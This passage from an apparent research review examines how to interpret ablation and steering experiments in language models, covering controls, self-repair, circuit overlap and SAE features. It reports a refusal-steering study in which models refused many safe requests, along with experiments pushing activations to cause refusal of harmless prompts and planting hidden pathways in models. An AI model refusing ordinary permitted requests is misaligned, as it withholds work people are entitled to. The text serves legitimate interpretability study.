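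*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) used ablation to strip a model down to the parts a task needs. The stripped-down model needed more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation to maintain good performance, presumably because zeroing irrelevant parts disturbed relevant ones.

Optimal ablation is the most cautious choice for a claim about reuse, because any performance drop that remains with the best constant can't be due to a poorly chosen one. But it requires a separate optimization for each component and task. Li and Janson caution that some spoofing may remain if every possible value carries at least weak information. Even the best constant deletes everything in the component, so the method can't distinguish reuse from co-location.

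### How later layers can hide an effect

An ablation can also have a misleadingly small effect. According to *The Hydra Effect*, ablating one attention layer causes another to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for individual attention heads in several families of models. The compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied considerably between prompts and sometimes exceeded the effect the ablation removed.

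This is usually called self-repair, which suggests that something switches on after the damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue for a simpler mechanism. Suppose one neuron adds 10 points to the correct answer, and a later neuron that reads its output subtracts 4, for a net contribution of 6. Ablating the first neuron stops both effects, so the answer loses 6 points rather than 10. The loss is 4 points smaller only because the later neuron has stopped subtracting, even though the network appears to have compensated.

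Ahmad and colleagues studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers set these neurons to several levels and measured the contributions of 81 directions later in the network. For 68 of them, the contribution changed reliably with the level, and 52 of those opposed the original signal. Straight lines fitted at three levels also predicted the contributions at intermediate levels fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91), which fits a counterweight that is always active better than a backup that starts at some threshold. The share of counterweights may be lower among other directions, because the researchers had picked ones linked to words for truth and falsehood.

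A network can use a component for a task even if ablating that component alone has no effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method that removes the main circuit for a task, then tests which of the remaining components have become important. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found a large effect of this kind in an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process an image as a sequence. Removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the individual removals added together. Scrambled disturbances of the same size compounded much less, so most of the extra damage came from losing what the blocks compute.

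Compensation affects the previous section's regression differently depending on where it occurs and what triggers it. If a later component responds to the harmfulness readout, its compensation is part of β. If the component responds directly to the ablated head, its compensation bypasses the readout and adds to α. Compensation before the readout reduces γ and weakens the instrument.

### Random components

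The easiest control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen components. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, used it on two models that answer questions about images, each with about 7 billion parameters. They ranked the neurons by importance on 300 images from each of ten categories, then masked increasing numbers of the top-ranked neurons and tested the models on new images. They tracked perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one.

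Lu and colleagues masked critical neurons in two models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, and compared the effect with that of masking equal numbers of randomly selected non-critical neurons. LLaVA-1.5 stopped producing any meaningful text after they masked five neurons in one part of its language model's MLP blocks, or four in another part. On pictures of cars, masking the five raised perplexity from 2.26 to about 8,560. InstructBLIP collapsed only after they masked between 1,000 and 14,400 neurons. Masking the randomly selected neurons had a negligible effect in both models.

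The control shows that LLaVA doesn't break whenever it loses five neurons. But it matches only the number of neurons masked. For LLaVA, Lu and colleagues ranked neurons only by activation size, so masking the top five changes the network's activity far more than masking five ordinary ones. A better control would mask neurons from the same layers with similarly large activations, if there are any.

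An ablation can also pass this control easily even if it has nothing to do with the task under study. Ablating the same five neurons caused the collapse in all ten categories, from dogs to pencil boxes, and the collapsed model also failed on plain text. This is an example of the problem Li and Subramani raised about components that are critical for every task.

### Random directions of equal size

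When the intervention is a direction, the researcher can use a control of exactly the same size. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) used such controls in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters, generating roughly 1.32 million outputs. In each layer, Srivastav found the direction that best separated two languages, such as English and Chinese, and added it to the residual stream while the model generated text. The controls were random vectors of the same length.

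In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering toward Chinese at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters in the output to 0.994, compared with 0.027 for the random vectors. Steering toward English lowered the share to 0.001, compared with 0.866 for the random vectors and 0.890 with no intervention. The size of the intervention can't explain these results.

However, some of the larger Qwen models drifted noticeably toward English when Srivastav added the random vectors, which complicates a related ablation result. Removing the language direction from Qwen 3.5-2B had little effect in early and middle layers, but at the last layer it reduced the share of Chinese characters from 0.890 to 0.176. Srivastav interprets this as a fallback to English and doesn't claim that the direction is strictly necessary for Chinese. If disturbed models tend to fall back to English anyway, an ablation that shifts them toward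 English needs its own random control.

The control also has to act at the same place as the ablation, since some parts of a network are more fragile than others. In Kousar and Zia's classifier, a disturbance of a given size did several times more damage at the attention blocks than at the Mamba blocks. They therefore took the exact change that mean ablation would make to a block's output and shuffled its coordinates. The shuffled change has the same length and enters at the same point, but no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

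On 50,000 images, the real and shuffled changes did almost equal damage in the smallest version of the classifier, differing by less than 0.05 percentage points when averaged over its blocks. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, the real ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one, so the method can detect lost content. The models differ partly because the first classifier had little damage to explain, since removing one block reduced its accuracy by at most 0.34 points on average. Kousar and Zia averaged over ten shuffles per block because single shuffles of the same change gave noticeably different results.

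### Are random directions a fair match?

A random direction is probably too weak a control. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that the layers of several language models move unnatural activations back toward the regions where natural ones lie. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant answers occupy two such regions. Pushing a single token's activation into the refusal region made the model refuse a harmless request. A random push of the same length would presumably be more likely to leave the activation in its original region, where later layers could correct it.

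Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They pushed early activations along directions for concepts such as gender and wealth, along mixtures of two of these directions, and along random directions, then measured how far the activations near the end of the network moved. If only the size of a push mattered, after allowing for the network's sensitivity to each direction, a mixture would have the same effect as a pure direction. They summarize the result with an exponent p, which is 2 in that case and higher if the network is especially sensitive to the pure directions. The average p was 2.42 for pairs of concept directions and 2.03 for random directions.

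With p at 2.42, an even mixture of two concept directions has to be only about 6% larger than a pure one to have the same effect. But a random direction mixes many features. If the same formula held for a mixture of 1,000 equally sensitive features, it would have to be about 1.8 times as large as a pure direction. This extrapolates well beyond what Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured, but it suggests that a random vector with the same length as a concept vector may not have the same effect.

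They also tested a stricter control, the random-difference direction. Their concept directions, like the harmfulness direction, are differences between averages, in this case over matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". A random-difference direction uses randomly paired prompts instead, so it reflects how activations naturally vary but doesn't represent any concept. Its exponent was 2.05, close to that of a purely random direction, so even this control doesn't reproduce the network's sensitivity to real features.

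Earlier studies of the same question disagree somewhat. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found that GPT-2's outputs were more sensitive to differences between real activations than to random directions, even random directions adjusted to vary like real activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) showed that some of these comparisons are flawed, because moving one activation toward another also removes part of the original, while a push in a random direction doesn't. Pushes that avoided this removal changed the output less. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), a random vector changed GPT-2-XL's output tokens more than an anger steering vector of the same length, but it didn't visibly change the kind of text the model wrote. Which disturbance counts as larger can therefore depend on the outcome measured.

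The best control for a harmfulness direction may be a set of directions for unrelated concepts, such as weather and formality, that are about equally active in the same passages. If removing the harmfulness direction lowers the reading score more than removing a random direction does, that may only be because removing any real feature disturbs reading. Comparing its effect with the effects of removing the unrelated directions would test this explanation.

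### Dose-response curves

Varying an intervention's strength can show whether its intended effect and the damage start at different strengths. Srivastav tested the steered Qwen 3.5-2B on 200 easy science questions in English and also tried asking it to answer in Chinese.

| Condition | Correct | Answers in a valid format | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 92.0% | 100% | 0% |
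| Prompt asking for Chinese | 85.5% | 99% | 70.5% |
| Moderate steering | 80.5% | 87% | 98% |
| Strong steering | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Strong steering was a complete success if judged only by the output language. Moderate steering changed the language nearly as much and kept most of the accuracy. Much of the remaining loss was due to formatting. Of the 174 answers in a valid format, 161 (92.5%) were correct, although the questions with invalid answers may have been harder.

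Prompting the model to answer in Chinese lowered accuracy by 6.5 points without any direct change to the activations, so part of the accuracy loss under steering may come from answering in Chinese at all. The further 5-point drop under moderate steering was not statistically significant. The comparison doesn't include random vectors, so it can't show how much of the drop would have occurred with equally strong steering in another direction.

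Lu and colleagues found a sharper threshold. As they masked the first four critical neurons in LLaVA, its descriptions of car pictures matched the pictures less and less well, but perplexity barely changed. Masking the fifth caused the collapse. A researcher who tested the model only with all five masked would have missed the intermediate stage, in which it still seemed to process its input correctly but described it poorly.

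Doses within the natural range are the most informative. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses were roughly linear there but leveled off once they pushed the signal beyond a full reversal. Researchers often work well outside this range. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, they typically get clear effects by setting an SAE feature to about five times its usual activation and incoherent text at ten times or more, but rarely track fluency or factual accuracy at each dose. Safe doses also differ between layers. In Srivastav's 20 full sweeps, each covering one model and one steering direction, strong steering always caused failures in the later layers, usually starting about three quarters of the way through the network.

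If the reading score falls at doses where ablating control directions does no harm, damage is a less likely explanation. A smooth dose-response curve for the targeted direction is weak evidence without matching curves for the controls, because damage and the effect of a co-located feature can also grow smoothly with dose.

### Comparison at equal overall damage

A researcher can match two disturbances by the harm they do instead of by their size. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed this in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* after their own results proved hard to interpret.

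Cui and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a language model make its activations useful for predicting brain activity. They used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* for about 100 minutes in their native English, Chinese or French. For each of six models, a regression predicted the scans from the model's final-layer activations. They then zeroed the 1% of weights that mattered most across all three languages. The correlation between predicted and measured brain activity fell by 60.32% on average.

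But this lesion also destroyed the models' ability to handle language. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to 3,792,672.75. Guessing uniformly from the model's vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 150,000, so the lesioned model did far worse than guessing. The lesion presumably impaired almost anything that depends on the model's activations.

Cui and colleagues name this degradation as a confound. They argue that two findings make pure damage less plausible, though they don't consider the matter settled. The first comes from a control in which they zeroed random weights. However, their importance score multiplies a weight's size by its accumulated gradients, so the targeted weights were probably larger than the random ones, and zeroing them would then have changed the network more. The second is that the losses were concentrated in the brain's language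 areas. But the intact models also predicted activity best in those areas, so general damage could also have caused the largest losses there.

They suggest varying the percentage of weights removed and comparing lesions that degrade language modeling equally. Suppose removing 1% of the important weights raises perplexity from 7 to 20 and lowers a reading score by 12 points, while removing 1% of random weights raises perplexity only to 7.5 and lowers the score by 1 point. This comparison makes the targeted lesion look highly specific. But if removing 8% of random weights also raises perplexity to 20 and lowers the score by 11 points, nearly all of the apparent specificity disappears.

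Comparing the ablation with a random lesion matched on perplexity requires both lesions to be mild, because two models that both produce gibberish can't differ much. It also assumes that perplexity captures overall damage, but two models with the same perplexity may have lost different abilities. The matching can also remove part of a real effect. If predicting ordinary text requires the harmfulness representation, ablating it raises perplexity because of the very reuse the researcher is testing for, and the random lesion has to do more damage to match that increase. A difference that remains after matching is therefore strong evidence of reuse, but finding no difference doesn't rule it out.

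### Double dissociation

Neurologists who study brain injuries have long faced the same ambiguity. If a patient can no longer do algebra but can still name objects, the injury may have affected a region specialized for algebra, or algebra may be harder, so that any injury impairs it first. If another patient can do algebra but can't name objects, the two cases form a double dissociation. Difficulty can't explain both cases, because algebra can't be both harder and easier than naming objects.

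*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating neurons selected for language tasks caused grammatical errors but left reasoning largely intact, while ablating neurons selected for reasoning about physical situations led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This comparison comes from reading the models' outputs, so it is less exact than a test score.

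The language-specific lesions in Cui and colleagues' study show a similar pattern and are better evidence than their main result. Zeroing the weights that mattered mostly for one language left the models working and mainly reduced the prediction of brain activity in native speakers of that language. General damage wouldn't reduce prediction mainly for English speakers after one lesion and mainly for Chinese speakers after another. The separation between English and French was less clear.

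Lu and colleagues showed only half of a double dissociation. When they masked vision components, the model's descriptions stopped matching the images but remained fluent. Masking the critical language neurons destroyed the text, so they could not tell whether the model could still interpret the image.

Testing a claim of reuse requires a third task, such as arithmetic. Refusing and reading should be impaired together, since both supposedly depend on harmfulness. The researcher would look for one ablation that impairs both and spares arithmetic, and another that does the reverse. For SAE features, Mechanistic Validity proposes a grid that crosses three interventions (ablating the feature, amplifying it and ablating a neighboring one) with three tasks (the one the feature's label suggests, a related one and an unrelated one). Even for the best-studied features, researchers have filled in only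 two of the nine cells. Studies of task circuits have gone further, as the next section describes.

A double dissociation rules out general fragility, but co-location can also produce one. For example, if the neurons that represent harmfulness also mark reported speech, ablating them will impair both refusal and reading but not arithmetic.

### Restoring the representation

Restoring the readout after an upstream ablation, as in the previous section, can separate co-location from reuse. Biologists do something similar in a rescue experiment, where they disable a gene and then put back what it produces to see whether the organism recovers. If h is the intact activation at the readout, h′ the activation after the ablation and d the unit-length harmfulness direction, putting back only the harmfulness component gives

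restored activation = h′ + (h·d − h′·d)d

Suppose the reading score is 80% in the intact model, 70% after the ablation and 77% after the restoration. If the restoration works cleanly, removing the harmfulness information caused 7 of the 10 lost points, and other effects of the ablation caused the remaining 3. The restoration would not bring back a marker for reported speech stored in the same place, so any loss due to that marker would remain.

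The restoration also needs a control, because undoing part of any disturbance may help. If the ablation moved the activation by 10 units, 4 of them along the harmfulness direction, the researcher can leave those 4 in place and undo 4 units of the remaining change. If that also brings the score back to 77%, the recovery isn't specific to harmfulness.

A restoration could succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways had no effect on ordinary test prompts but could become active when an intervention pushed the network into an unusual state. By switching them off, Liu and Chen could tell which interventions had produced the expected answer only through a planted pathway.

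Checking whether the edited activation looked natural didn't help. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation performed worse than chance in every model. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others.

Liu and Chen got better results from a test further downstream. They reran each intervention while keeping every later neuron within its range from normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect on the decision disappeared. If all of it disappears, the intervention relied on abnormal activity. The test was good at detecting planted pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

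How often this happens in ordinary models seems to depend on the model and the method. In GPT-2 and Pythia without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, for interventions that Liu and Chen optimized to succeed without using the task's main direction. Optimized interventions also exploited planted pathways most often. Restoring a value recorded from the intact run requires no optimization, so it is probably safer than training a new direction until the reading score recovers.

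## Do unrelated tasks depend on the same components, neurons or features?

To fill in a grid of lesions and tasks, researchers need a separate lesion for each task. They usually start from the task's circuit, the set of components that the model relies on to perform the task. The circuits of two tasks may overlap because the model solves both tasks in the same way, because every task needs the shared components, or because those components do two unrelated jobs.

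### Overlap as a sign of a shared algorithm

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, made an early case that overlap reflects a shared algorithm. They studied GPT-2 Medium on two tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completed sentences like the one about Mary and John. In the other task, it read a description of three colored objects and was asked for the color of one. They replaced each attention head's output with its output on a slightly different prompt, and kept the 2% of heads that mattered most. Of the 32 heads, 25 (78%) were common to both tasks.

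The two circuits also seemed to follow similar steps. Some heads detected a repeated word, and later heads, called mover heads, copied a word from the prompt into the answer. Inhibition heads steered the mover heads away from the repeated name in IOI, while a different group of heads steered them toward the right color in the color task. A third task, predicting a plausible end year for a war, overlapped much less, sharing only 4 of its 18 components with the color task and 3 with IOI.

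Merullo and colleagues' best evidence came from a repair experiment. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the color questions correctly, although it always named one of the three colors. The researchers forced four attention heads to attend to the two wrong colors. Three were inhibition heads, and the fourth lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. Much of this gain is unsurprising, since the intervention itself singled out the wrong colors. It is more informative that the mover heads then paid less attention to those colors, as the IOI circuit predicts. If the mover heads merely happened to have two unrelated functions, we would not expect a signal from IOI's inhibition heads to redirect their copying of colors.

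So the experiment is evidence against co-location for that one connection, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the connection for colors. In the unmodified model, the inhibition heads slightly interfered with the right answer.

### Testing every circuit on every task

Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks by ablating each task's circuit and measuring the effect on all the other tasks. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating true-or-false expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, which contain multiple-choice science exam questions. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

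Ablating every unit separately would have taken too long, so Li and Subramani estimated each unit's importance from gradients. They took the difference in the unit's activation between a prompt and an altered prompt with a different answer, and multiplied it by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. They used two methods to compute the gradient. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages it over several points between the two prompts, and RelP (relevance patching) uses modified rules to compute it.

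For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of units with the highest scores. The units were either whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) or single MLP neurons. A task's circuit consisted of the units that made the list in at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Three measures summarize the results:

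- Recurrence is the average share of an example's top units that belong to the task's circuit. Li and Subramani call this reuse, but it compares examples of a single task, so a high value doesn't mean that two tasks share anything.
- Necessity is the accuracy after ablating a random set of the same size and composition, minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit, divided by the accuracy of the intact model.
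- The specificity gap is the number of points a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average number it loses when the other five tasks' circuits are.

Suppose a model gets 90% of addition problems right. Removing the addition circuit lowers its accuracy to 30%, removing a random set of components lowers it to 80%, and removing another task's circuit lowers it to 35% on average. Necessity is high, at (80 − 30)/90, or 0.56. But the specificity gap is only 35 − 30, or 5 points, so the addition circuit is hardly more important for addition than other tasks' circuits are.

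The actual results for whole components were similar to this example. Recurrence is the median over models and tasks, and the other two measures are averages.

| Units | Method | Recurrence | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
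| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The same components (heads and blocks) matter from one addition problem to the next, but they matter about as much for science questions. Few neurons recur across examples, but those that do matter much more for their own task than for others. The contrast also holds when activations are replaced with their averages instead of zero, with gaps between tasks of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons.

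### Why whole components look general

This is partly because the models have few MLP blocks. MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in the two Gemma models' EAP-IG circuits. The base Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and its addition circuit contains 24 of them. Any other set of about 24 blocks would be almost the same, and a model with only two working MLP blocks presumably can't do much of anything. A gap near zero was therefore almost inevitable in this case.

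The random control has a related problem, because matching the addition circuit's composition would require 24 MLP blocks from outside the circuit, and there are only two. This makes the necessity of whole components hard to interpret, at least for EAP-IG. Neuron circuits don't have this problem, because each model has more than 200,000 neurons to draw from.

Li and Subramani looked more closely at Llama-3.2-3B, where the six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total. The other three were attention heads. One put about three quarters of its attention on the marker that begins every text. Another put 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in IOI. The third tended to attend to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

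A head that finds the important words in any prompt is useful for many tasks. Ablating it would impair both addition and IOI because both tasks use it, not because of how the network happens to pack its features. But the head carries digits in addition and names in IOI, so the tasks may share an operation without sharing any particular information. In the regression of capability scores on a readout, α would capture most of the effect of ablating this head, because the head affects the two tasks through different representations.

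Overlap in components is therefore equally consistent with reuse, co-location and general machinery. Li and Subramani found substantial overlap even between addition and the science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common. This weakens the inference from the 78% figure, but it doesn't refute Merullo and colleagues. They counted only attention heads when they compared IOI with the color task, so MLP blocks can't have inflated their figure. Their repair experiment also tested a connection between heads directly.

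### Addition, and the choice of method

Li and Subramani also divided each pair of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one task, this time using only components that were on the list for every example. For five of the six tasks, ablating the shared components did the most damage, and ablating the exclusive ones hurt other tasks about as much as the task they belonged to, or more. For addition, however, ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks.

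Some whole components may therefore be fairly specific. In the Gemma models, the components with the highest scores for addition were mostly in the last few layers, where an ablation has fewer later components to disturb. However, this result is only half of a double dissociation. No other task had exclusive components whose ablation damaged it far more than it damaged the other tasks, so addition may just be easier to damage.

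The circuits also depend heavily on the method used to find them. Importance scores from two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Li and Subramani compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an index of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56, so switching methods changed a component circuit more than switching tasks did.

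This makes it risky to compare overlap percentages from different studies. The specificity gaps are more reliable because they come from actual ablations, and both methods gave the same contrast between components and neurons.

### How specific are neurons and features?

The large gaps for neurons are evidence against nonspecific damage, but the circuits differed in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for the color questions had about 6,900 neurons, and the one for ARC Challenge had about 170. The gap for the color questions could partly reflect this difference, since ablating the color circuit disables far more of the network than ablating any other circuit.

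The ARC Challenge result is more convincing because that task's circuit was the smallest. Ablating its roughly 170 neurons reduced the model's accuracy on the task by at least 55%, while ablating the other tasks' larger circuits reduced it by 31% or less on average. If the damage were general, ablating the larger circuits would be expected to reduce accuracy more.

Li and Subramani also repeated the analysis on this model with SAE features. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, averaging 226 features instead of 2,242 neurons, but they were no more specific. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of a task's original accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Average recurrence was 17.3% for features, 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% for components.

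Feature circuits weren't noticeably more specific than neuron circuits. They should have been if the co-location of several functions in the same neurons caused most of the remaining damage to other tasks and SAEs separated those functions well. So either much of the damage has another cause or the SAE features still mix functions.

Similarities between the tasks may explain some of this loss of accuracy. Three of the six tasks require a lettered answer, so a feature that prepares the model to give one could matter for all three, whatever knowledge the questions require. An average over five tasks hides this. If ablating the circuits for the other two multiple-choice tasks each removed 65% of the model's accuracy on ARC Easy, and ablating the remaining three circuits had no effect, the average loss would be 26%. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges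 a similar limitation in its comparison of two tasks with yes-or-no answers. Because the answers have the same form, the results can't distinguish shared weighing of evidence from shared processing of the answer.

Ablating only the features that a task's examples share carries the opposite risk, of missing a mechanism that the task depends on. On IOI, ablating the 256 features that recurred across sentences left accuracy at 100%. But when Li and Subramani ablated each sentence's own top features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that pick out the right name vary from sentence to sentence.

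### Features that recur across tasks

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* looks for shared features more directly. It covers four tasks in which Gemma 2 2B has to use information or examples in the prompt: copying a word that followed an earlier pattern, assigning labels to groups of words, applying made-up rules, and translating words. The researchers selected features that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of a task's prompts. Using three kinds of SAE, they found between 4 and 78 such features per task.

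Some features recurred across tasks. The highest Jaccard index was 0.40, between copying and labeling, although for one kind of SAE it never exceeded 0.13. None of the features appeared in a separate set for recalling which country a city is in, partly because of the selection rules. A feature for France would never be active in 90% of prompts about different cities, so the two sets were unlikely to overlap much.

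The ablations had a good control for nonspecific damage. For each set of features, the researchers also ablated 20 random sets of the same size, with similar activation strength and frequency. Targeted ablation did more harm than the average control in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. In the clearest case, ablating nine features reduced labeling accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating the random sets reduced it only to 93.6% on average.

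This makes it likely that the loss depended on which nine active features were disabled. But the researchers tested each set only on the task for which they had selected it. A feature that is active before nearly every answer might be necessary for all answers, so the experiment can't distinguish features that the two tasks reuse from features that every task needs. That would require ablating only the features common to copying and labeling, then testing both tasks and some unrelated ones.

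In the same work, the researchers also tested whether a feature has a consistent effect. They removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in the logits, the model's scores for every possible next token. Of the 239 features selected for the four tasks (counted separately for each task and SAE), only three changed the logits in roughly the same direction each time. Among the features for recalling countries, 25 of the 10,632 with enough data did so.

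A feature that helps the model copy words should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Its effects then point in different directions in logit space, even if it raises the correct answer's score by the same amount every time. Researchers can therefore still estimate a single β for the correct answer's score, but they need to check that it is stable across prompts. The directions of the effects can't show whether the feature has one flexible function or several unrelated ones.

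### Modules of co-active features

A concept may involve many features in different layers. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped features of Gemma 2 2B into modules by linking features in neighboring layers whose activity rose and fell together across a prompt. Some modules corresponded to concepts, such as China, and others to relations, such as "capital of". Replacing one country's module with another's made the model answer about the new country in 96% of cases.

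To test specificity, Deng and colleagues ablated the modules for one task and measured accuracy on all three. When testing the same task, they excluded questions about the concept and relation whose modules they had ablated. The intact model answered every question correctly.

| Ablated modules | Country facts | Word translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
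| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb changes | 73% | 64% | 63% |

Ablating the modules for country facts or translation did little harm to other tasks, so broad damage is unlikely to explain their effects on their own questions. But ablating the modules for verb changes, such as forming the past tense, hurt unrelated country questions almost as much as other verb questions, while ablating the country modules left the verb task intact. The verb modules may include general-purpose components, or ablating them may disturb the network more. A random control of matched size would have helped distinguish these explanations, but there was none.

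The selection procedure also favored specific modules. Deng and colleagues excluded every feature that was active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text. In preliminary tests, ablating the more frequently active features had made the output incoherent. The remaining modules suggest that some knowledge is separable from the rest, but they don't show how much each task also depends on the excluded features.

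### Removing one capability and keeping the rest

In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) trained a change to the model's weights that would remove one capability and damage as little else as possible, rather than finding a circuit and observing what its removal damages. The change to each weight matrix had rank 2, so it could act along only two directions. They trained it toward making correct and incorrect answers to the target task equally likely, and penalized any effect it had on ordinary text.

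Fu and colleagues applied the method to five capabilities of Llama-3.2-1B. Accuracy on the target task fell by 20 points (translation and analogies) to 43 points (IOI). The average score on 24 other sets of test questions was 0.50 before the edit and between 0.47 and 0.50 after it, and perplexity hardly changed. They also used eight standard methods to find important components, and added noise to the components each method picked. With one of these methods, the noise lowered IOI accuracy by 18 points, but it also raised perplexity from 11.1 to 210 and reduced the average score on the other test questions to 0.05.

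The comparison shows that a model can lose much of its accuracy on IOI without a broad loss of other abilities. The collapse under the cruder method must therefore have come from something other than worse performance at IOI, such as nonspecific damage or the loss of other functions in the same components.

But successful removal doesn't rule out reuse of a representation. Training could leave the representation intact and block only the last step that turns it into an answer. Other tasks could then keep using it without their scores falling. To exclude this, researchers would have to check that a readout of the representation had fallen along with the target accuracy. Fu and colleagues also caution that the directions they found are not necessarily unique or minimal.

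Because the general score is an average over 24 tasks, it could also hide damage to the tasks most likely to share a representation with the target. If one closely related task lost 20 points and the other 23 lost nothing, the average would fall by less than one point. Separate scores for each task would reveal such damage.

### Predicting side effects before steering

If side effects depend on how features overlap inside the model, some of them should be predictable without intervening. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested this on 300 SAE features in each of four models. Duan steered with each feature and measured how consistent its effect on the output was across contexts. Duan also measured collateral spread, which is the number of features in a later layer that changed by more than a set threshold, divided by the size of the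 change in the output.

The predictors came from the unsteered model and included how often a feature was active, which other features were active with it, how strongly its direction would affect the output if nothing intervened, and how closely its direction lined up with those of its nearest neighbors. In all four models, a combination of such predictors did better than the feature's frequency or activation strength alone.

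The best single predictor of the number of later features that moved was crowding in GPT-2 small (rank correlation 0.47) and the direct effect on the output in Llama-3.1-8B (0.46). Duan then used the predictions to choose new features and steered with them in new contexts. In Llama, the features predicted to do best had a collateral spread of 0.209, against 0.281 for those predicted to do worst, but their effects were no more consistent. In GPT-2 small, they had both a lower spread and more consistent effects. The benefit was less complete in the two other models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

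In GPT-2 small and Llama, the two groups changed the output by similar amounts on average. Larger effects from some features, the simplest form of nonspecific damage, are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the difference in collateral spread. The correlation with crowding suggests interference between nearly parallel directions, at least in GPT-2 small.

Duan's measure doesn't rule out reuse, however. A later feature may change because its direction overlaps with the steered feature's, or because the model normally computes it from the steered feature. The measure counts both as collateral. It also doesn't include task scores, so steering a feature with a wide spread could leave every capability intact if later layers ignored the changes.

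## What else changes when features tied to safety are altered?

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified a feature linked to refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, hoping to make the model safer. The model refused more dangerous requests, but its scores on factual recall and reasoning fell, even though the researchers found no test question that it had refused to answer.

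### Amplifying refusal in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the model's sixth layer. To find candidates, they gave the model one plainly dangerous request and listed 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each feature in turn, which means holding its activation at a fixed value c whatever the text. If z is the feature's usual activation and d its direction, clamping changes the vector h to

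h′ = h + (c − z)·d

The main experiments used feature 22373, which increased refusals the most, with clamp values of 10 and 12. The tests were also run with the runner-up, feature 20528. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K has grade-school math problems. The refusal rates are for the WildGuard test set, which mixes safe and unsafe requests.

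| | No steering | 22373 at 10 | 22373 at 12 | 20528 at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 79.1% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 19.5% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 57.5% |
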